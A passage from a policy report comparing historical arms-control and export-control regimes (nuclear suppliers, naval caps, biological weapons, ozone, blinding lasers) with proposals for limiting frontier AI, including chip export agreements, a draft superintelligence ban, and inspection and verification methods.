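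Aviation was less mature in 1944 than this comparison implies. The convention lists airworthiness as a subject for standards, but also log books, maps, signals, weather reports and the licensing of crews. ICAO adopted its first standards in 1948, on licensing, before any jet airliner had entered service. In 1954 two British Comet jets broke up in the air because of metal fatigue, which their designers had underestimated, and regulators revised their requirements afterward. Standards bodies can likewise start with procedures for AI and add limits as knowledge improves.

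It is harder to say whether they can revise quickly enough. ICAO usually takes two years, during which several generations of AI models would appear. Its convention also exempts aircraft types from a new airworthiness standard if they are submitted for certification within three years of its adoption, which is reasonable for machines that fly for decades. The network of AI institutes took about 20 months from its founding to issue its first guidance, and its members have yet to agree on best practice for testing agents. European standards bodies missed their deadline for the technical standards behind the EU's rules on high-risk AI, which is one reason those rules were postponed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models took less than ten months to draft, but a single regulator organized the work and the code had the backing of a law.

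Shared procedures would still be useful to rivals who agree on little else. If American and Chinese evaluators recorded their methods in the same way, each government could interpret the other's warning about a model's hacking ability. They could begin as the three institutes did in 2024, by running public tests on a model that anyone can download, which would expose no secrets. They would then have to decide what result should stop a release, which the network's guidance leaves open even for its ten friendly members.

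## Informal groups of supplier countries

Exporting countries can hold back a country that has not agreed to any limits by refusing to sell it the equipment it needs, whereas a standard restrains only the countries that adopt it. If several countries make that equipment, they have to refuse together, and since the 1970s they have done so through informal supplier groups.

### How suppliers refuse together

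The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) works as follows.

1. Members agree on a list of goods and on conditions for selling them.
2. Each government writes the list into its own law and rules on its own exporters' license applications.
3. A government that refuses a license for a dual-use item notifies the other members.
4. A member that receives an application to send the same item to the same buyer consults the government that refused before approving it.

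The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls the last step the "no undercut policy". Reitmann (2025) explains in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that without this policy, buyers could "shop around" until somebody sold to them. But the policy requires only consultation, so a member may still approve the sale.

The group never votes on a license and has no formal secretariat or general budget, according to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Japanese diplomats in Vienna keep the records, and the United States runs the information-sharing system. Importing countries have no vote but must promise not to use the goods for weapons. Since 1992, most have also had to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities before they can buy a reactor.

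Learning that one supplier has refused a sale can lead a second to refuse too, even if nobody would punish it for selling. Suppose two countries make a machine that a third could use to build weapons. The sale is worth 6 to the seller, in arbitrary units, and each supplier would suffer 8 in harm if the buyer got the machine. A supplier that expects the other to sell may as well compete for the order, because it will face the danger anyway. If it knows the other has refused, it should refuse too, because selling would bring it 6 − 8 = −2. But if it would suffer only 2, perhaps because the buyer is friendly, selling would bring it 6 − 2 = 4, and consultation alone won't stop it.

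### The four groups compared

Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes* describes four main groups of supplier countries. All four decide by consensus, and their rules are not legally binding.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1975, by seven nuclear exporters | 1985, on Australia's initiative | 1987, by the G7 | 1996 |
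| Goods | Nuclear and related dual-use items | Chemical and biological items | Missiles, drones and their parts | Conventional arms and other dual-use items |
| Members | 48 | 43 | 35 | 42 |
| Russia and China | Both belong | Neither belongs | Only Russia belongs | Only Russia belongs |
| After another member refuses a dual-use sale | Consult before approving | Consult before approving | Consult before approving | May approve, then notify the others |

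The Soviet Union was one of the seven nuclear supplier countries that met in London in 1975, the year after India's nuclear test. Despite their rivalry, neither it nor the United States wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The Western governments in the group also belonged to another supplier group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which they used to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc.

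COCOM members could block one another's exports. When the Cold War ended, they replaced COCOM with the Wassenaar Arrangement, partly to give Russia access to Western technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia joined, and members gave up the power to block each other's sales.

### What the groups slowed and what got through

Supplier groups have probably slowed some weapons programs, but it is hard to say by how much. In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked on a ballistic missile, the Condor II, with help from European companies. After the MTCR began in 1987, its members cut off much of that help. Argentina gave up the missile in the early 1990s and joined the group. It was also short of money and under heavy American pressure, so export controls explain only part of the decision.

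Pakistan got around the supplier countries' controls. In 1978 France backed out of selling it a plant for extracting plutonium, but Pakistan was already working on enriching uranium instead. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had brought home centrifuge designs from a job in the Netherlands, and Pakistani agents bought parts from European companies. Much of this trade was legal because the early control lists named centrifuges but omitted many of their components.

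Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya, and the network shipped them through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the NSG, but some of Khan's middlemen worked in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa, which were members. In 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, after their intelligence services had penetrated the network.

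The NSG usually closed such gaps after a buyer had used them. While the group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, Iraq bought dual-use goods for its secret nuclear program. The NSG added those goods to its rules in 1992. In 2004, the year Khan confessed, it adopted a "catch-all" rule that gives governments a basis for blocking exports of unlisted items they suspect are for a weapons program.

### India's exemption and Russia's vetoes

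In 2008, on American initiative, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted India from the requirement to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. The exemption allowed sales only for peaceful purposes and to civilian facilities under IAEA inspection (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, keep its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the group's export rules. The exemption brought a potential supplier under those rules, but it also rewarded the country whose test had led to the group's creation. Members have never agreed on whether to admit India.

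Russia and China had already claimed exceptions of their own. Russia supplied fuel and equipment to India, citing reactor safety and an earlier agreement. In 2004 China also cited an old agreement to justify supplying reactors to Pakistan. Reitmann reports that other members disputed both justifications. Those members could not enforce their view, and neither exporter had much to fear from its customer.

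Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did wider damage, because both countries belong to the NSG, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia held the MTCR's rotating chair that year, and most members stopped working with it on tasks such as visits to non-member countries. The NSG and the MTCR could not agree on public statements after their annual meetings. Reitmann adds that NSG members now share less information about refusals because they are reluctant to reveal sensitive details to rivals. That weakens the no-undercut rule, which depends on members telling each other about refusals.

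Russia has vetoed new entries on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. It has also kept Montenegro from joining, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Wasil and colleagues list the vetoes of new entries under noncompliance, but the rules allow members to withhold consent, so better verification would not prevent such vetoes.

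SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found that all four groups still made small updates to their lists in 2025, however, so "paralysis" is too strong a word. A growing number of countries and the European Union have also adopted the additions that Russia vetoed in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members can thus maintain old controls together and add new ones separately, but the new controls don't bind members that choose not to adopt them.

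### Whether AI chips suit this form

Supplier groups work best when there are few suppliers, their governments fear the same buyers, and customs officers can recognize the goods. If each supplier country has an independent 90 percent chance of refusing a dangerous sale, three suppliers will all refuse 73 percent of the time, but twenty will do so only 12 percent of the time.

Advanced chips depend on very few suppliers, which favors a supplier group. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two Japanese companies make about half the silicon wafers for advanced electronics,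 according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*.

Unlike trained models, chips are also countable objects, although customers abroad can rent their computing power without importing them.

New suppliers outside these groups weaken them. North Korea, which never joined the MTCR, sold missiles or missile technology to Pakistan, Iran and others in the 1990s. The European Leadership Network notes that many countries outside the NSG can now export items useful for a nuclear weapons program, and that admitting them would make consensus harder to reach.

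Developing countries have long complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) keeps them from peaceful nuclear technology. Reitmann answers that governments refused only 0.04 percent of the European Union's exports on export control grounds in 2022. That figure leaves out sales that companies never attempted, and the complaint is also about who writes the rules. South Africa, a member, held out for changes when the group wanted stricter conditions on enrichment technology.

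### Chip controls among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. If it had acted alone, Chinese companies could still have bought some of that equipment from Dutch and Japanese competitors. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the American controls as coordinated with both countries. The three governments reached an understanding in early 2023 but did not publish it. Japan and the Netherlands then adopted rules that did not name China. Japan began to require licenses for 23 types of chip-making equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for some of ASML's less advanced machines in September.

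The Dutch and Japanese governments negotiated under some pressure. The United States claims the right to control foreign products made with American technology, so it could have restricted some of their companies' sales itself. When it extended that claim in December 2024, it exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. Like members of a supplier group, the three governments license exports nationally and keep similar control lists, but they have not published a common list or a rule against undercutting each other's export denials.

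The United States tried to turn this into a wider system in September 2024, when it placed new controls on chip-making equipment, quantum computers and other goods, and let companies ship many of these goods without a license to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* treats the controls that countries adopted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement that year as an early step toward a new regime, possibly without Russia. No single member can veto such a system, but the United States decides whose controls count as equivalent. In January 2025 the Biden administration also sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips, but the Trump administration soon dropped the plan.

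### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Seven countries launched the Trump administration's own initiative, Pax Silica, in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026), including the European Union (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

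The *Pax Silica Declaration* committed its signatories to little. It mentions reducing "excessive dependencies" and the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, but it contains no control list and no promise to refuse a sale. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

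In November 2026 ten countries signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a "shared endeavour", in the words of *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

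Phoenix Television's *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security, EU prepares to follow* (2026) says the declaration covers raw materials, ports and energy systems as well as chips. The US State Department proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. But the signatories have no common control list or legally binding system of joint export restrictions against China.

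The first ten signatories did not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, or the Netherlands. Phoenix Television, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within the week, though some EU members feared the broad wording could limit their freedom to regulate technology.

### The proposed Secure Chips Agreement

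Belfield proposes to turn the chip controls into a safety agreement. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met safety rules set by a new international AI agency. A country that failed to meet the rules could buy chips again once it complied. Trager and colleagues' certification plan would restrict exports in the same way and also ban imports from countries that don't comply.

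Belfield would build the system in four phases.

1. Each top chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Sellers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check at random for diversion.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, for instance to verify a chip's location.
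4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency.

The threat depends on chips going out of date so quickly that a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long. It also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms could weaken the case. Excluded countries would have more reason to smuggle chips, train with fewer of them or make their own. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to qualify.

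By December 2026 no government had joined such an agreement. The existing arrangements contain only parts of it.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Terms on exports | Rule on undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment controls since 2022 | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Separate national licensing of similar goods | None published |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Cooperation on enforcing each country's own policies | None |
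| San Francisco Declaration | Ten countries at first | Shared responsibility for protecting technology, without a common list | None announced |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Nobody: a scholar's proposal | Large quantities of top chips only for countries that meet safety rules | No member may supply a country that fails |

### An agreement that does not need China

The United States and its allies can form a chip suppliers' group without China's agreement, so a group is easier to conclude than a cap or a ban. An economist at the National University of Singapore, quoted by Fortune (2025), argued that a small founding group makes early coordination on sensitive issues easier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime both began with seven members and grew. Supporters can also argue that export controls give the United States something to offer China later.

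China's government sees the San Francisco Declaration as an attempt to shut it out, and its foreign ministry responded by rejecting "small circles" in AI. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of "blockading the AI supply chain" and predicted higher costs and slower innovation. That view gives China a reason to distrust an American cap on computing power, as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan.

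COCOM offers some evidence that countries can restrict a rival's access to technology and still reach arms control agreements with it. The Soviet Union signed SALT I and the INF Treaty while Western countries were restricting its technology imports. In 1987, the year of the INF Treaty, the US government was furious with a Japanese company for selling the Soviet navy machines that made quieter submarine propellers. But the treaties limited missiles, which the Soviet Union could build without Western help. AI is different because the United States is withholding the same chips that a cap would have to count.

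Belfield argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would be less hostile than the present controls because it offers excluded countries a way to regain access to chips. The offer is valuable to China only if the United States would sell its best chips to a safe but powerful competitor. The present controls exist largely to prevent that, and Belfield himself thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. If China learns to make enough good chips, it could also supply the countries that the group refuses.

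A group that included both countries would need to focus on goods that both want to keep from others, as the superpowers wanted to do with nuclear technology in 1975. AI models that could help terrorists make biological weapons might qualify. But companies in both countries publish models that anyone can download without review by a licensing officer.

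## Prohibitions and numerical caps

Prohibitions and caps limit what members do themselves, so governments find them much harder to accept than supplier groups, which limit what members sell to others.

A ban on possession forbids a state from having a technology, while a ban on use lets the state keep the technology but forbids a particular use of it. A phase-out is a cap that declines on a set timetable, usually to zero.

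| Limit | Historical case | What the other parties have to count or see | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on possession | Biological weapons, 1972 | That the thing exists nowhere in the country | No superintelligence |
| Ban on use | Blinding lasers, 1995 | The act itself, usually afterward | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons |
| Cap | Large warships, 1922 | How many there are, and that none are hidden | A ceiling on computing power for training |
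| Phase-out | Ozone-damaging chemicals, 1987 | Production and trade each year, against a falling limit | A ceiling that falls as training methods improve |

A rival checking a cap of ten battleships has to count ten and be fairly sure nobody is building an eleventh. To check a ban on a germ, it has to be sure that no freezer in the country contains any. A ban on use needs less checking in peacetime because a breach tends to leave evidence, but that evidence comes after somebody has been hurt.

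### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 ships, some still under construction.

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. Japan had asked for a higher share, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for less. Japan accepted the lower cap, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to fortify new bases in much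 of the western Pacific.

The race in battleships stopped, and the navies competed in what the treaty still allowed. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a country could have, so all five navies built cruisers of about that size. The United States, Britain and Japan did not cap their cruisers, destroyers and submarines until 1930. The treaty also allowed navies to convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Two ships that Japan converted, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

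Many Japanese officers regarded the lower ratio as an insult. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and within a year Japan had begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The ratio had made the treaty possible by fixing the ranking of the five navies, and it failed once Japan no longer accepted its rank. A cap on AI that preserved an American lead could give China the same grievance.

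### Germs, 1972

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether a substance is legal depends on its purpose. States may not keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but a laboratory may grow the same culture in the same fermenter to make a vaccine. James Lewis, in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that even breweries, whose equipment can also produce weapons, were considered for restriction in earlier efforts at control.

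The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they expected to lose little if someone cheated. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, judging that its nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organization, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The Americans suspected the truth but had no right to visit. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and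 revealed how large the program was. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention disarmed neither superpower, because the United States had given up its weapons beforehand and the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons program in history. The convention has still had some value. It now has 189 parties, none has withdrawn, and no government openly claims a right to such weapons. However, a government that wants them can remain a party and lie about its weapons program.

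### Ozone-damaging chemicals, 1987

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members report three figures each year, and the limit applies to the result:

**consumption = production + imports − exports**

The members tightened the limits as evidence accumulated and substitutes appeared.

| Decision | Limit on CFCs in industrial countries |
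|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | A freeze at the 1986 level, a cut of 20 percent from 1993 and of 50 percent from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None after 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None after 1995 |

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs. For chemicals the protocol already covers, members can speed up the timetable for everyone by a two-thirds vote, without ratification by national parliaments. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

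Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. China and India held back from joining until richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra cost of switching to substitutes. The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion. Some of the companies that made CFCs also made the substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed regulation for years but announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

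Anyone with the right instruments can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have now phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-damaging chemicals they set out to control. Downs and colleagues argue that the treaty mainly codified existing plans. That may be true of the 50 percent cut, but it is less convincing for the complete phase-out, which went twice as far and came sooner.

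### Blinding lasers, 1995

In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, added a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. The weapons were close to deployment. A Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the US Army had been developing another, which it canceled that month.

More than 100 states have joined the ban on blinding lasers. The ban has no inspectors, and they would be of little use because armies own thousands of lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. It permits those lasers even if they blind someone by accident. Nobody has documented the systematic use of blinding lasers in war since the ban.

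### Why some of these limits held

The Montreal Protocol and the laser ban have held. The battleship cap held for 14 years and then ended, and the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban from the start. Ease of detection doesn't explain the difference by itself, because battleships were the easiest of the four to count and lasers are among the hardest.

How much a government stood to gain from what a treaty forbade better explains whether the treaty held. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers because they could already stop enemy soldiers by shooting them. Soviet leaders, unlike American leaders, thought biological weapons were worth having, and the convention did nothing to change their minds or expose their program. Japan wanted a larger fleet more as it planned to expand in Asia, and the naval treaty offered it nothing new in return for keeping its fleet small.

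The Montreal Protocol changed what its members stood to gain. Substitutes made CFCs less useful, the trade rules penalized countries that stayed outside, and the fund paid countries that would otherwise have refused to join. Four cases are too few to prove a rule. The treaty may also have created some of the conditions for its own success, since chemical companies might have developed substitutes more slowly without the threat of a treaty.

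Like CFCs, frontier AI is a commercial product. But no substitute offers the same benefits, and the Chinese and US governments both expect it to become more valuable every year. Funding for poorer members would do little to persuade either country, since both are rich.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a complete draft agreement. The agreement would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make it safe. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a model against that definition or reliably predict its abilities before training, so the draft caps the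 number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve in writing, and only with methods on an approved list |
| Less than 10²² | No approval needed |

A stricter limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, so the cap is below what companies already use. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington treaty, which named the ships each navy had to scrap. However, companies could keep using their existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. These allowances are its nearest equivalent to the CFC substitutes.

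The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, they would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The draft also forbids owners from linking small groups of chips together to get around the rule.

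A cap on computing power would not stay effective for long on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 1.2 × 10²² (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴) in four years. Almost every run the cap was meant to stop would then fit far below it. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. To enforce the ban, the two governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations.

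The training cap is much like the cap on battleships, because both apply to large, expensive objects that a rival can count. The research ban is closer to the ban on biological weapons, because a few people with ordinary equipment could break either ban, and an inspector would have to judge their intent.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Either could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so as drafted either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. The two governments would still have spies and satellites, and a veto would look suspicious, but Soviet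 behavior after Sverdlovsk looked suspicious too.

If a country went ahead with banned AI development, others could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centers.

### How limits end

The draft has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during those months it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. It could still face military action afterward if it resumed development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for such terms. A government might refuse to join for fear of being trapped by them.

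*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys how earlier treaties provide for their own ending and finds that none of them defines what would count as success and allow the limits to end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

| Treaty | Length | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | Two years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
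| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made unlimited | Three months | North Korea in 2003, though many members do not accept that it has left |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
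| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |

A long notice period did not keep Japan in the Washington Naval Treaty. The Soviet Union never used its right to leave the Biological Weapons Convention, because it gained more by staying and cheating.

Finke proposes a five-year cap on AI training. During that time, a new organization would write the conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it expire. A member could leave on four months' notice after "extraordinary events".

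Finke considered simpler triggers and found faults in each. A fixed end date is clear, but companies can spend the last year preparing to race. A rule that lifts the cap after a period without AI accidents gives anyone who wants to keep the cap a reason to cause an accident. It also assumes that an accident-free period under the cap predicts safety after the cap is lifted. Judging progress in safety research directly would be more accurate, but experts don't agree on what to measure.

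The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. But a short notice period also gives any member that has quietly prepared to leave an advantage over the others.

The two proposals also differ in what happens when the United States and China disagree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limits continue unless both agree to loosen them. Under Finke's plan, the cap ends after five years unless the parties agree on what comes next, so one government could end it by rejecting every proposal. Governments may find it easier to sign an agreement they can end, but they would also have to plan for its expiry.

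### Narrow limits on military use

The United States and China have so far agreed only on how AI may be used. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Only China's public agreement was new, since the United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. The statement does not cover the steps before that decision. If a president used nuclear weapons because software wrongly reported an attack, a human would still have made the decision.

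The two governments' Shenzhen promise of November 19, 2026, is broader. Bessent's account in AsiaOne was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy those words by approving a campaign, even if drones then chose every target without human approval. A rival would also have trouble checking the promise, since a strike looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered it. But neither military has much reason to let a machine start a war, so the promise may need little checking.

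Trump and Xi were further apart on general rules. Trump rejected global regulation as a threat to innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). His statement did not commit China to any limit on training. Lewis warns in his CEPA essay that China might enter talks to slow the United States down. He says that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

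Two days later, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, ended with a promise of more talks. They were held under the same convention that had produced the laser ban. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They settled for two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026) and left open whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026.

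The consensus rule didn't prevent the laser ban, because the major military powers were willing to give up those lasers, but they expect to need autonomous weapons and are not willing to give them up. The News International reports that some observers now favor a separate process outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel landmines took that route in 1997. Most countries joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five NATO members that border Russia decided to leave.

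### The case for ambitious limits

Nearly all the evidence so far suggests that a deep limit on frontier AI is unlikely. Supporters of such a limit argue that the easier agreements address the wrong danger. Scher and colleagues think that companies competing to build superintelligence will probably build it before anyone knows how to control it, and that it could then kill everyone. They add that even a 10 percent chance of this, a figure they say many experts find plausible, would be intolerable in any other field.

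If they are right, the kinds of agreement that work best for other dangers would do little about this one. A hotline can stop an accidental war, but it would not stop companies from training more powerful models. A duty to report accidents helps other countries avoid repeating them, but it would not help if humanity could not recover from the first one. Governments tightened the ozone rules after scientists found a hole in the ozone layer, and regulators changed the rules for jets after crashes, but a limit on superintelligence would have to be in place before a disaster proved the need for it.

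Waiting could also make a limit harder to enforce. As training methods improve, inspectors have to watch smaller groups of chips, and ordinary computers might eventually be enough for the restricted training. Companies also spread chips to more countries every year. A government that waits until agreement is easier may therefore find that compliance has become impossible to check. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign their draft today, but they published it so that leaders would have something to work from if that changed.

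The argument depends on its premise about superintelligence. Someone who expects the worst harms to come from war or terrorism has less reason to accept the proposal's acknowledged drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead, possible leaks of secrets and some risk of authoritarian abuse. Lewis, for example, argues in his CEPA essay that AI is not a weapon and that governments should amend existing treaties instead. He also thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to set a lasting threshold. The pace of improvement in training methods supports him on this point and is also why the draft bans research.

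### The reply that a ban binds only the honest

The main objection to an ambitious ban is that a government could sign it and continue the banned work in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A ban that only the United States obeyed would therefore delay superintelligence by roughly that long, and China would take the lead.

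A government that believed the draft's account of the danger from superintelligence would have little reason to cheat, since it would be endangering itself. But a government that privately thought the danger was exaggerated could sign to hold back the others, and nobody could tell from a government's speeches which view it held.

So a ban needs verification, and how much verification is possible depends on which sites inspectors may enter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that inspectors could immediately start counting chips in known data centers and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. Showing what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still answer users' questions but could not join the others in a large training run.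 Most of the other methods would need years of development. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a cheating government could spread one training run over many small data centers, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to watch small sites as well as large ones.

They argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Such access would bring back the problem Coe and Vaynman described, because inspectors would be working inside the buildings where each country keeps its most valuable models. Counting chips also does nothing to verify the ban on research, since a government could open every data center and still be unable to prove that its scientists had stopped looking for better methods.

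## An international inspection agency compared with a standards body

Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's data centers. Governments could give that job to an international agency instead. Hatz found that scholars who propose institutions for AI often model them on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A standards body like the aviation organization ICAO is less demanding. It writes common rules and audits how governments apply them, but it doesn't search for things a government has hidden.

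### How nuclear inspectors work

The IAEA's inspectors mainly check whether a country has taken nuclear material from civilian use to make a bomb.

1. The country declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and reports later changes.
2. Plant operators measure what comes in and goes out, and the agency checks that the figures add up.
3. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind.
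4. If the agency can't explain a discrepancy, its board can declare that the country has broken its obligations and refer the case to the UN Security Council.

The accounting in the second step uses a simple formula:

**unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock**

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 250 should end with 450. If it ends with 446, four kilograms are missing. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms, so the gap could be a measurement error or half the plutonium for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also need seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit.

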